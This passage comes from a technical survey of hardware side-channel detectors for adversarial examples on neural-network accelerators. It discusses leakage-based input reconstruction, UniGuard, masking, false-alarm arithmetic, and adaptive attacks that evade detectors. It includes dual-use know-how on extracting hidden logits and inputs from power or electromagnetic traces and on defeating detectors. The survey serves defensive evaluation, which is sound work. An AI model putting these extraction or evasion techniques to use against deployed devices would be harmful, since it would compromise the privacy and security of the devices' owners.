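|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 25 °C | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| MNIST, 70 °C | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| MNIST, victim network with different weights | 98.9% | 92.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 25 °C | 88.0% | 65.0% |
| MNIST, larger FPGA, second board | 98.9% | 55.1% |
| MNIST, larger FPGA, same board | 98.9% | 73.0% |

These scores measure how often a reconstructed image keeps its class, not how closely it matches the original. A generator that drew the same typical 7 for every 7 would score almost as well as the originals. The thesis also reports structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. It averaged 0.62 for MNIST at 25 °C and 0.38 for Fashion-MNIST, so the clothing images lost much more of their detail.

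The generator could in principle serve as a detector. A defender would classify the rebuilt image and flag the input if the label differed from the accelerator's prediction. Rebuilding an adversarial image would probably remove the fine perturbation and restore the original label. But on clean Fashion-MNIST images, the two labels would disagree at least 23% of the time, because accuracy falls from 88% to 65%.

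Meyers also reconstructed speech recordings, as waveforms and as spectrograms, from a dataset of 35 spoken words. These inputs are much larger than the images, which makes the attack harder.

Training can strengthen or weaken the leakage. Meyers trained networks so that their power draw followed the predicted label more closely, which raised the accuracy of label recovery by up to 33%. DetectX also trains a network to produce a more informative signal, but uses it for defence. In another experiment, training a network to leak less reduced the success of input reconstruction by about 66%. A detector that uses the same traces would probably lose much of its signal too.

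### Leakage can help build adversarial examples

Some suppliers return only the predicted label, because the class scores would help an attacker estimate gradients. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2023) recovered these hidden scores from a microcontroller's electromagnetic emissions. They recovered all ten logits of a digit classifier within five traces and used the logits to create adversarial examples.

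All of these examples fooled the classifier, compared with 56.6% of those built on a substitute network. The attack took about 1.9 million requests, mostly to prepare on a copy of the device, while the substitute needed 6,000. The attack also requires physical access to the target, which most attackers in the detection experiments don't have.

### Monitoring with the same sensors

In the monitoring experiments, Meyers recorded an accelerator's normal voltage profile and looked for departures from it. The monitor detected out-of-distribution inputs, such as noisy images, that lie outside the range of the training data, and it could flag them before the accelerator produced its prediction. For networks with low-precision weights, the thesis reports better detection than existing methods.

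A separate monitor took less than a second to detect hardware faults, including flipped bits in memory and signals stuck at one value. Neither result applies directly to adversarial images, which are close to normal ones and may appear only once.

*A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2023) uses the idea to detect attacks. Its system, UniGuard, places a TDC beside NVDLA on an FPGA and averages the readings to reduce noise. A neural network then classifies each trace as benign, adversarial, backdoor or model extraction. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to train a copy of the model.

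For the tests, Yan and colleagues generated 400 MNIST networks with 2 to 18 layers. They give accuracies for all four categories, and again with adversarial and extraction inputs merged into one:

| Input | Four categories | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Adversarial | 68.6% | 92.1% |
| Backdoor | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Model extraction | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| Overall | 87.9% | 94.0% |

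The paper's headline figure of 94.0% is for adversarial inputs and extraction queries combined. Yan and colleagues merge them because some extraction attacks create their queries with adversarial methods. This is reasonable if the detector only has to raise an alarm. The distinction matters more if the owner wants to reject a single adversarial image but block a user who is trying to extract the model.

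Some of the attacks were easy to detect. FGSM could change each pixel by up to half the full brightness range, and some extraction queries were pictures of clothing sent to digit classifiers. Accuracy in the merged category fell to 62.6% when the detector was tested on DeepFool and a new set of extraction queries, neither of which it had seen in training.

In the backdoor experiment, UniGuard may instead have learned to recognise the poisoned networks, not the triggered inputs. Planting a backdoor changes a network's weights, and Yan and colleagues split their data by trace, so the same networks may appear in both the training and test sets. Meyers could use power draw to identify the running network with 100% accuracy. Running clean images through the poisoned networks would show whether UniGuard was recognising the networks.

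The sensor uses less than 0.5% of the FPGA's logic, but that figure excludes the detection network, which ran on a server with a desktop GPU. The board sent its raw traces to another computer over Ethernet. Anyone who intercepted them would have the kind of data Meyers used to rebuild images.

### Masking hides the average

Designers of cryptographic chips often prevent leakage by masking. To mask a bit b, the chip picks a random bit r and works with two shares, r and b ⊕ r, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Each share on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the value of b.

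Suppose that power is proportional to the number of ones the chip holds. Without masking, the power is 0 for b = 0 and 1 for b = 1. With masking, there are four equally likely cases if b is:

| b | r | Shares | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

The average power is 1 for both values of b. In a layer with 1,000 neurons that each output one bit, a typical shirt might activate 400 neurons and a coat disguised as a shirt might activate 450. Without masking, a detector reads 400 for the shirt and 450 for the coat. With masking, both average 1,000, so a detector that relies on average power can't tell them apart.

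The spread of the power readings still carries some information. A zero gives a power of either 0 or 2, while a one always gives 1, so the standard deviation is 24.5 for the shirt and 23.5 for the coat. A detector would need about 2,400 repeated inferences to distinguish the two at three standard errors, even with no measurement noise. A precise trace that showed each bit separately would reveal more, since a power of 1 occurs only when b = 1. Masking therefore also depends on noise to hide individual values.

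Masking a whole network takes a lot of extra resources. If the two shares add up to the activation, the chip can compute a weighted sum on each share separately, which doubles the multiplications. ReLU is harder to mask because it depends on the sign of the activation, which neither share reveals on its own. Meyers cites a fully masked network that needed almost six times the resources of the unprotected one.

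### An alternative for Edge TPUs

Masking needs changes to the hardware, so a buyer can't add it to Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices such as cameras. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) instead protect the model's weights by training several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights. The device picks a version of each layer at random for every inference.

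Accuracy changes by less than 1%, but model size and inference time grow linearly with the number of versions. In convolutional layers, the Edge TPU has to compute every version and discard all but one, so three versions need three times the multiplications.

This method increases the variance of the leakage but leaves its average unchanged. A detector that checks a single trace would have to find the same signal in more noise. It could recover the signal by repeating the inference and averaging the traces, which would not work with masking, but detection would take longer.

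Kurian and colleagues measure leakage with a t-test that compares traces from one fixed input with traces from random inputs. A score below 4.5 counts as no detectable leakage, and most of the network met this limit in a configuration with very different versions. The test checks whether average traces depend on the input, and many detectors rely on the same dependence. If a chip passes the test with many traces, a detector that looks for the same average difference in one trace is unlikely to find it. A vendor who protects the weights this well may therefore disable the buyer's detector.

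### Limiting access to the signal

On an existing FPGA, the owner can connect the sensor only to a trusted detector circuit that outputs a single bit (flagged or not flagged), so the raw trace never leaves the chip. This prevents misuse of the defender's own sensor, but not of a probe or sensor that someone else adds. Lomet and colleagues note that FPGA tools can block some simpler sensors, but that TDCs remain hard to block.

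The circuit could also keep only coarse statistics. DetectX's sum for a CIFAR-10 image, for example, fits in 24 bits, while even a black-and-white 28 × 28 image can contain 784. A sum that small can't specify the whole image, but it could reveal the class, because identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits. To protect the image, the circuit must compute the statistic as the readings arrive and never store the full trace.

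Coarser data also weakens detection. When Yan and colleagues halved the sensor sampling rate, UniGuard was 93.2% accurate with readings averaged in groups of 10 and 83.9% with groups of 50. At a third of the original rate, accuracy fell to 87.9% and 54.1%.

A new chip could combine masking with digital counters like SAMURAI's. The detector would read the counters, so it would not need the power leakage that masking removes. The counters would also have to work on the shares, because recombining the shares to count zero activations would expose the masked values through the counters' power draw. This design costs the most and needs the chip designer's cooperation, but it is the only one of these options that also protects the model and its inputs from an outside probe.

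## Testing a detector: false alarms, drift and informed attackers

Most of the experiments described so far use at least as many adversarial inputs as benign ones. A deployed device may go for days without an attack while its temperature and supply voltage change, and an attacker may know about the detector. A convincing test has to cover these conditions.

### One attack in 10,000 inputs

Ding and colleagues report that EMShepherd catches 94% of adversarial inputs and flags 10% of benign ones. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector with those rates raises about 1,000 false alarms (0.1 × 9,999) and catches 0.94 attacks per 10,000 inputs on average, or about 1,060 false alarms for each attack caught. If a person took one minute to check each flag, finding one attack would take almost 18 hours.

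A balanced test set hides this problem. This detector's F1 score is 0.92 with equal numbers of adversarial and benign inputs, but 0.002 with one attack in 10,000 inputs. Ding and colleagues' formula always gives the score for equal numbers.

The table applies the same calculation to results from earlier sections:

| Detector and test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alarms per true alarm |
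|---|---|---|---|
| EMShepherd, Fashion-MNIST | 94% | 10% | 1,060 |
| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 98.15% | 3.98% | 405 |
| Image features, ship pictures with FGSM | 99.8% | 0.47% | 47 |
| AdvScan, all tests | 99.99% | at most 0.047% | at most 4.7 |

The tests used different datasets and attacks, so the table is not a ranking of the detectors. The real share of adversarial inputs is unknown and must vary between applications. But if attacks are rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the last few percentage points of detection rate.

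*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. This rate is a tenth of the one in EMShepherd's test, but it would still produce about 100 false alarms per attack in this example. At 1%, a camera that processes 30 images per second would raise about 26,000 false alarms a day. At AdvScan's intended rate of 1 in 100,000, it would still raise about 26 a day.

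Some attacks last for many frames, so a monitor could require several consecutive flags before raising an alarm. If errors were independent between frames, requiring five flags would cut EMShepherd's false-positive rate from 10% to 0.001% and its detection rate from 94% to 73%. This works if measurement noise causes the false alarms, but not if they come from something unusual in front of the camera, such as a coat, because it will still be there in the next frame.

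### What zero false alarms can prove

If a detector's true false-positive rate is p, the probability that N independent benign inputs cause no false alarms is (1 − p)ᴺ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of this result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

So a detector that flags none of 300 benign inputs could still have a false-positive rate of 1%. The limit for AdvScan in the table comes from applying this rule to the estimated 6,400 benign inputs in its test. Confirming a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 benign inputs without a false alarm.

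The limit is much looser for a single class. AdvScan has a separate profile for each class on each device, and its test probably included only 100 benign inputs per profile. A profile that flagged 3% of benign inputs could easily have passed. Recording the same 100 images many times would give a better estimate of the measurement noise, but it would not show how the detector responds to other images.

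The rule is less useful for missed attacks, because the attacker chooses the adversarial inputs, whereas benign ones come from the detector's surroundings. EMShepherd caught all 9,000 C&W examples aimed at the label "trouser", so it probably misses fewer than 0.04% of examples made in the same way, but an attacker can make them differently.

### Benign inputs that look like attacks

A low false-positive rate on an ordinary test set doesn't establish what the detector responds to. Several kinds of control can help:

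| Control | What frequent flags would suggest |
|---|---|
| Genuine inputs that the network misclassifies | the detector finds errors, whatever their cause |
| Rare but genuine inputs | it finds unusual inputs |
| Random noise of the same size as the attack | it finds noise |
| Altered inputs that keep their correct label | it finds alterations, even harmless ones |
| Clean copies measured under the same conditions as the attacks | it finds a measurement effect, such as warm-up |

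The network in EMShepherd's main test is 91.2% accurate. If a detector for such a network flagged 60% of the benign images that the network misclassifies and 1% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate would be 6.2%, and 85% of its false alarms would be classification errors. A hospital might welcome these alarms, since a wrong diagnosis is harmful with or without an attacker, but a security team that investigated every flag as an attack would waste most of its time. Reporting the false-positive rates for misclassified and correctly classified images separately would let each user judge the detector for their own purpose.

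In one test, Ding and colleagues trained a version of LeNet-5 on correctly labelled FGSM examples, then counted FGSM images as noisy but benign because this network could classify them. At a threshold that caught every C&W example, EMShepherd flagged 2.6% of all benign images and 5.1% of the FGSM ones. If the test used equal numbers of clean and FGSM images, the rate for clean images was about 0.1%, and nearly all the false alarms came from the FGSM images.

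Moitra and Panda, by contrast, count it as a success when DetectX flags random noise, so its false-positive rate would not be comparable with EMShepherd's even if both were tested on the same images.

Rare inputs are harder to test because standard datasets contain few of them. A profile built from 100 images of sandals may include none with high ankle straps. If 1% of the inputs in use are of a kind the profile lacks, and the detector flags half of them, the false-positive rate rises by half a percentage point. In the example with one attack in 10,000 inputs, that adds 50 false alarms per attack.

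### Drift over time and between devices

A hardware detector can also raise false alarms when the inputs haven't changed. A 1% rise in supply voltage increases dynamic power by about 2%, which could be more than the difference in power between a benign image and an adversarial one. Transistors leak more current as they warm up, and their behaviour changes as they age. Other software on the chip also draws power, and can interrupt the inference and shift the trace in time.

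The effect of drift depends on what the detector measures. A small shift in timing changes AdvScan's correlations, but a uniform rise in power doesn't. DetectX's score is a total, so it changes when power rises but not when timing shifts slightly.

A small shift in a distribution can greatly increase the false-positive rate when the threshold is far out in the tail. In the earlier example, a class's benign correlations have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the detector flags anything below 0.806. If warming lowers every correlation by 0.05, the threshold is only 2.2 standard deviations from the new mean, and the false-positive rate rises from less than 1 in 100,000 to about 1.5%.

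Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that AdvScan can't distinguish an attack from a hardware fault, a model update or ageing. They propose rebuilding the profiles periodically. This should correct for slow changes such as ageing, but not for daily temperature swings, unless the profiles cover the whole temperature range. Rebuilding also requires inputs that the defender knows are benign. If someone has tampered with the model, a new profile would record its altered behaviour as normal.

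Differences between copies of a device raise the same problem. Manufacturing variation, the resistor and the position of a probe can all change the trace. AdvScan ran on two different models of microcontroller, each with its own profiles. The results show that the method can work on both, but they don't show whether a profile from one device works on another. Ding and colleagues tested EMShepherd on one board.

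The best evidence on transfer between boards comes from Meyers' attacks, which reconstructed images from voltage traces. On the smaller FPGA, a generator trained on one board also worked well on another, even at 70 °C. On a larger FPGA, a classifier correctly labelled 73.0% of the reconstructed digits from the original board but only 55.1% from a second one. Leakage models can transfer, but sometimes with a large loss of accuracy.

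A detector may transfer less well than these attacks because it measures how far a trace is from normal, and a shift in the traces changes that distance directly. To recognise a digit, a model only has to find the nearest of ten classes, and the nearest class may stay the same if all the traces shift slightly.

Testing whether a profile transfers between devices also takes more than a couple of boards. If a profile worked on two randomly chosen copies of a device, it could still fail on up to 78% of all copies, according to the exact formula above. It would have to work on 29 out of 29 to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails on fewer than 10%. The defender should build the profile once and then measure the false-positive rate on other copies, at different temperatures and voltages, with other software running, and again some weeks later. Rebuilding the profile before each measurement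 would hide the drift.

Digital detectors such as Ptolemy largely avoid this problem. They read exact activations, so two working chips that do the same arithmetic give the same result for the same image.

### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

Research on software detectors shows how much an informed attacker can change the results. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

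- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector, but doesn't have the trained detector or the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than first reported even against the zero-knowledge attacker, because the C&W attack was stronger than the attacks in the original tests. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 98% of C&W examples on MNIST when the attacker didn't know about it. The informed attack succeeded against it every time, and the average L2 distance from the original images rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

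The class-mismatch hypothesis can be checked against a result for KDE, one of the software detectors that Ding and colleagues compared with EMShepherd. The version tested compares an input's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of C&W examples scored as more typical than the images they came from, although the attack wasn't designed to fool the detector. These activations are the input to the network's final layer, whose power AdvScan measures. AdvScan's near-perfect results on CIFAR-10 are hard to reconcile with this finding, though the networks and attack settings differed.

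The detector that did best randomly switches off neurons (dropout) and checks whether the prediction changes. It still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, but their reformulated attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but people still couldn't see them. An evaluator who stopped after the first attack would have greatly overestimated the detector.

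*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that any proposal for a defence must include an adaptive attack. The attack must come after the defenders have finalised their design, and any change to the design requires a new attack. The paper also recommends scoring each image by the attack that does best on it. Suppose two attacks each evade a detector on 30% of images. If they never succeed on the same image, an attacker who can use both succeeds on 60%, but averaging their success rates would still give 30%.

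By 2020, most new defences came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them, although nearly all had come with such a test. One of the defences was a detector that combined two checks on each image. Their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without the detector flagging any images.

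Another detector came from researchers who "seemed to have done everything right", but the attack in their adaptive test had a slightly wrong goal. A better goal reduced robust accuracy (the whole system's accuracy under attack) from 30% to 11% at a false-positive rate of 5%. Tramèr and colleagues then doubled the number of attack steps and added random restarts, but accuracy fell by only one more percentage point. Such checks can't prove that no better attack exists, but a large further drop would have shown that the attack was still too weak.

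Their main lesson is that no adaptive attack can serve as a standard test. For any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it, so the evaluator has to look for the weakest part of each design. AdvScan's test falls well short of this because the attacker only lowers the strength of standard attacks. Gan and colleagues' test of Ptolemy comes closer because it targets the activations the detector uses.

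### A sanity check for very high detection rates

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose that the network classifies an image x correctly, the detector accepts x, and every image within distance ε of x is either flagged or classified correctly. If an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to get z, the new classifier searches every image within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns the network's label for that image.

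The search always finds something, because x is within ε/2 of z. Whatever it finds is at most ε from x, and the detector accepted it, so its label must be correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but it shows that a claim of robust detection implies a robust classifier. Tramèr applied this argument to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

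AdvScan's test on CIFAR-10 included changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value. If its detection rate held for every change of that size, a classifier could resist changes of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels out of 255, on almost every image that the network normally gets right. The detection rate probably holds only for the attacks in the test. The comparison is a useful warning, although the proof applies less directly to hardware, where noise might make the detector accept a bad image by chance during the long search that the proof requires.

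### Recent standards

*Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the attack's changes stay within the stated limit, and reporting how often the attack succeeds. Without that success rate, readers can mistake a failed attack for a successful defence. *GraphRectify* (2026) transfers software detectors between networks, and its final evaluation uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector together.

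Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, compared a new software detector with three earlier ones on four image datasets. When the attacker had full knowledge, all four detectors failed on two of the datasets, and only the new one remained effective on the other two. An independent team should repeat the test, because it would have more reason to look for the new detector's weaknesses. Rojas also notes that most detectors are never tested against an attacker who knows both the classifier and the detector.

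*Position* (2025) argues that weak evaluations have often held back research on adversarial attacks more broadly, even for small changes to images, and that attacks on language models are harder still to evaluate.

Publishing a detector's code would help other researchers find its weaknesses. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they studied without the original code. Researchers who build a hardware detector should also publish its traces, so that others can check the false-positive rate and look for differences between recording sessions. Testing a new attack would still require the device, because a new image produces a new trace.

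### Is leakage too complex to attack?

Ding and colleagues did not test their claim that the electromagnetic signal is too complex for an adaptive attack, but it has some indirect support. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against patches, which are patterns that an attacker places in a scene. Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences, but defences with complex or random models resisted them relatively well. A hardware trace is also complex and noisy, and the attacker usually can't see it.

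But a detector can reduce a complex signal to a simple decision. AdvScan reduces 5,000 samples to one correlation, and EMShepherd reduces its trace to one anomaly score. An attacker's approximate model of the leakage therefore only has to predict which side of the threshold the final score will fall on, not every sample. EMShepherd's classifiers learned to recognise clothing from the traces, which suggests that ordinary machine learning can capture part of the relationship between inputs and leakage.

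Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge tests also suggest that an attacker may need only an approximation of the detector. On MNIST, an attacker who built a version of the KDE detector from a separate 5% of the training data did as well as one with the real detector. Against the dropout detector, 90% of the examples that worked on one network also worked on a second one trained on different data, and slightly larger changes to the inputs raised this to 98%. These were software detectors without measurement noise, so the results may not apply to detectors that use power traces.

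Tramèr and colleagues found that an attack that replaces part of a defence with a smooth approximation works only if that part is already almost smooth. Individual bit flips are not smooth, but their total over thousands of activations may change more gradually. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether an approximate leakage model would be accurate enough, and none of the tests of EMShepherd or AdvScan measured this.

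An attack based on such a model may fail because the model is poor, so the evaluator should report how well the model predicts the detector's score on new inputs. It would also help to test a version of the detector that reads exact activations. If an informed attacker can defeat that version, the real detector's security depends mainly on noise and on the attacker's ignorance of the leakage. The evaluator should run each adversarial input several times on the real device, because the detector may flag an input in some runs and miss it in others.

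Differences between devices could make such an attack harder. If one profile works on every copy of a device, an attacker can buy a copy and learn how the detector will respond. That copy is less useful to the attacker when each device needs its own profile, but the defender then has to measure every device before using it. An evaluator could measure this trade-off by preparing the attack on one device and testing it on several others.

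## Combining hardware detection with robust models

A detector doesn't have to catch every adversarial input if the network it monitors already resists most of them. Adversarial training trains a network to classify images correctly when an attacker has changed them by no more than a stated limit, but the protection is imperfect within that limit and unreliable beyond it. A detector doesn't change the network's answers, but it can reject inputs that still fool the network. The combination works well only if the detector catches those inputs.

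### How robust networks are now

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, some of which use the network's weights and others only its outputs. As of 2 April 2026, the leading network for CIFAR-10 classified 93.68% of clean images correctly, and 73.71% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An ordinary network on the list scored 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which is much harder, the leading network scored 75.22% on clean images and 42.66% under attack.

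*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) presents the leading CIFAR-10 network, which was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. A network of this design has about 366 million weights, while the smaller microcontroller in AdvScan's tests has 256 kilobytes of permanent memory. A variant of ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, reaches 87.35% accuracy on clean images and 58.50% under attack. Small devices therefore tend to run less robust networks, which leaves more adversarial inputs for a detector to catch.

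### When both layers fail

An attack on the combined system succeeds only if the network misclassifies the input and the detector accepts it. If F stands for "the input fools the network" and A for "the detector accepts it", the success rate is

P(F and A) = P(F) · P(A | F)

Suppose attacks fool a robust network 30% of the time. If the detector catches 90% of the inputs that fool the network, 3% of attacks succeed (0.30 × 0.10). If it catches only half of them, 15% succeed.

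The detection rate in this calculation must come from inputs that fool the robust network. Out of 1,000 attacked images, 300 fool the network and 700 still get the correct label. A detector that flags 900 of the 1,000 has a detection rate of 90%, but those 900 could include all 700 harmless images and only 200 of the 300 that fool the network. Then 10% of attacks would succeed, rather than the 3% that a 90% detection rate would suggest. A detection rate measured on an ordinary network is also unreliable, because the attacks that fool a robust network may look quite different.

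The two layers may also fail on the same inputs. EMShepherd missed about a third of the C&W examples aimed at "shirt", a class that LeNet-5 itself confuses with coats and pullovers. Suppose two thirds of the inputs that fool a robust network involve similar classes. If the detector catches 67% of these inputs and all the others, it catches 78% overall, and 6.6% of attacks succeed. An attacker who can choose the target class would use only similar classes and succeed 10% of the time.

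The device also refuses some benign inputs, 26 in every 1,000 at a false-positive rate of 2.6%. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, the device refuses about 260 benign inputs for every attack. With a network that attacks fool 30% of the time, a detector that catches 90% of the successful attacks prevents 0.27 of them per 10,000 inputs, or one for about every 960 benign refusals. With an ordinary network that every attack fools, it would prevent one for about every 290. Adversarial training raises this ratio because it reduces the number of successful attacks without reducing the number of benign refusals.

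A detector based on class mismatch suits a robust network better than a detector that responds to noise. If the network labels an attacked image correctly, there is no mismatch, and the detector should accept the answer. A noise detector may still reject the correct answer.

### EMShepherd on an adversarially trained LeNet-5

Ding and colleagues tested this combination in the experiment from the previous section, using a LeNet-5 trained on FGSM examples. The network remained weak against C&W, but with an anomaly threshold of 0.7 the detector caught every C&W example. Its false-positive rate was 2.6% overall and 5.1% on FGSM images. As a class-mismatch detector should, it accepted about 95% of the FGSM images, which adversarial training was meant to handle, even though the detector itself had never trained on any.

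This result is better than EMShepherd's on the ordinary LeNet-5, where it caught 93.8% of C&W examples at a false-positive rate of 10%. Attacks on the more robust network may have needed larger changes, which left a clearer trace. The choice of target classes could also explain the difference. EMShepherd normally has a separate threshold for each class, but the paper gives only one for this test. If the test covered a single target class, such as trousers, 100% detection would not be an improvement, because the detector already caught every C&W example aimed at trousers on the ordinary network.

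The experiment is modest evidence that the layers complement each other. It shows that traces remain informative after one kind of adversarial training, and that the detector can catch an attack that this training doesn't stop. But FGSM takes a single step, and training on it usually gives weaker protection than training on PGD. Ding and colleagues don't report the number of test images, the robust network's accuracy or how often C&W fooled it, so the joint success rate can't be calculated. They also didn't test an attack designed to both fool the network and evade the detector.

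A more useful test would be to train the network with PGD, attack it within the same limit, and record traces only for the images that still fool it. Moitra and Panda already report joint rates of this kind for DetectX, such as the 59.4% on TinyImageNet.

### What a strong detection claim implies

Tramèr defines a score that counts refused benign inputs and successful attacks together. The system gets credit for an image only if it accepts the clean version and classifies it correctly, and if it refuses or correctly classifies every altered version within distance ε. A system that refuses everything scores zero. When a paper gives only separate rates, the score is at least

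1 − (clean error rate + false-positive rate + miss rate)

The sum may count the same image twice, so the true score can be higher. An AUC alone isn't enough to calculate this bound, so Tramèr's comparison leaves out detectors for which only an AUC was reported.

The reduction from the previous section turns any such system into a classifier that scores at least as well at distance ε/2, without a detector. Tramèr compares it to an error-correcting code. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because the result is neither 000 nor 111, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message. The classifier treats accepted images as valid messages, so it handles a refused image by looking for an accepted one nearby.

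Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by refusing an image z if any image within ε/2 of z gets a different label from z. Suppose the detector accepted z with a wrong label, where z lies within ε of a clean image x. Every image within ε/2 of z would then have that wrong label, including the point halfway between x and z. But that point is also within ε/2 of x, where the robust classifier gives the correct label, so the detector can't accept z with a wrong label.

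This detector would refuse many benign images. If built from RobustBench's leading network, it would handle changes of up to 16/255 for 73.71% of images. Its guaranteed accuracy on clean images would be at most 73.71%, compared with 93.68% for the network itself. Like the classifier from the first construction, the detector would take far too long to run.

To apply the reduction to the earlier example, suppose a paper claims that its system keeps joint failures to 3% at 8/255, with a false-positive rate of 2.6% and a clean error rate of 6.3%. Its score is then at least 88%, which implies a classifier that is 88% accurate under attacks of up to 4/255. Tramèr put the best accuracy at that distance, without extra training data, at about 79%. Networks have improved since, so the claim would be ambitious but possibly true. The same claim at 16/255 would imply 88% accuracy at 8/255, well above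 the 73.71% achieved by the top model on RobustBench, and would need very strong evidence.

Researchers have published claims of this kind about their detectors. One claim, for a CIFAR-10 detector, implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr notes that most of the detectors in the survey had been tested only against fixed attacks.

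One objection is that unlimited computing time may make the implied classifier easier to achieve. Tramèr replies that a shortage of data, not computing power, seems to limit robustness today. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but not on new ones. Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, also fit the pattern. A certified detector scored 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier in the comparison scored 39% at half that perturbation size, 4/255.

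A detector can still be worth having, since doubling the distance an attacker must move an input is a real gain. The reduction also concerns the best possible attack, so a hardware detector may stop many weaker attacks without implying any breakthrough, as long as its designers don't claim more than that.

### Multipliers that make mistakes

Hardware can also resist attacks by changing the computation. *Defensive Approximation* (Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues, 2020) replaced the multipliers in a network's convolutional layers with simpler circuits that make errors. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. The circuits approximate only the mantissa multiplication, because errors in the exponent could ruin the network's accuracy.

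The multiplier consists of many full adders. Each takes two bits, A and B, and a carry bit C from another adder, and outputs their sum as a two-digit binary number. The approximate adder ignores C and copies B to the low digit and A to the high digit. Its output is 2A + B instead of A + B + C, an error of A − C, so four of the eight possible inputs give a wrong result. In 100 million random multiplications, the approximate result was too large in magnitude 96% of the time, and larger numbers generally produced larger errors.

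The network needed no retraining. Its accuracy fell from 97.93% to 97.67% on MNIST and from 81% to 80% on CIFAR-10, and the simpler circuits reduced energy use by up to 50%. Adversarial examples built on an exact copy of the MNIST network fooled the approximate one 1% (C&W) to 28% (PGD) of the time. On CIFAR-10, eight attacks succeeded 12% to 38% of the time.

These figures apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the special hardware. The 1% for C&W is also unsurprising if its examples barely crossed the decision boundary, because a small error anywhere in the network could push them back across it. When the attacker had full access to the approximate network, attacks still succeeded but needed larger changes. The average L2 distance rose by 5.12 for DeepFool and by 1.23 for C&W.

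In the tests with full access, Guesmi and colleagues used only two attacks and a limited number of images, because emulating the multiplier in software was so slow that a single adversarial example took five to six days. The attacks followed the approximate network's gradients, which may be unreliable because the multiplier's errors jump as its inputs change. An attacker could instead compute gradients with ordinary multiplication and use the approximate network only to check the results.

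*DNNShield* provides a less favourable test of approximation defences, varying the confidence of C&W and similar attacks on two larger networks. Most of the defences did relatively well against low- and medium-confidence examples, but those with fixed error rates did not detect high-confidence ones well enough. This makes sense, because an example deep inside the wrong class stays there after a small error. *DNNShield* proposes a rival defence, so its comparison isn't neutral, but an attacker can easily raise C&W's confidence by choosing a larger κ.

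### Switching precision at random

The accelerator in *2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) picks a precision between 4 and 16 bits for each inference and rounds the network's weights and activations to it. An attack prepared at one precision often fails at another, perhaps because the rounding differences outweigh the perturbation. Adversarial training also uses a random precision at each step, with separate batch-normalisation statistics for each precision.

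An earlier study, *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019), also found that attacks made at one precision transfer very poorly to another. But low precision alone protected poorly, and could make gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust, so choosing the precision at random matters more than lowering it.

The table gives the accuracy of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 under attack, with and without random precision:

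| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With random precision |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.17% | 65.15% |
| PGD on the average of all precisions, 20 steps | 51.17% | 60.14% |
| C&W (L∞) | 57.88% | 71.44% |
| Bandits, which needs no gradients | 59.75% | 71.75% |
| AutoAttack | 47.18% | 54.56% |

Accuracy on clean images barely changed. The second row shows Fu and colleagues' own adaptive attack, which assumes the attacker knows every precision the accelerator can use. The network was 60.14% accurate under this attack but only 54.56% accurate under AutoAttack, which was not designed for this defence. An attacker with more knowledge should do at least as well, so the adaptive attack was too weak. The network's true robust accuracy is at most 54.56%, and a better attack could show that it is lower.

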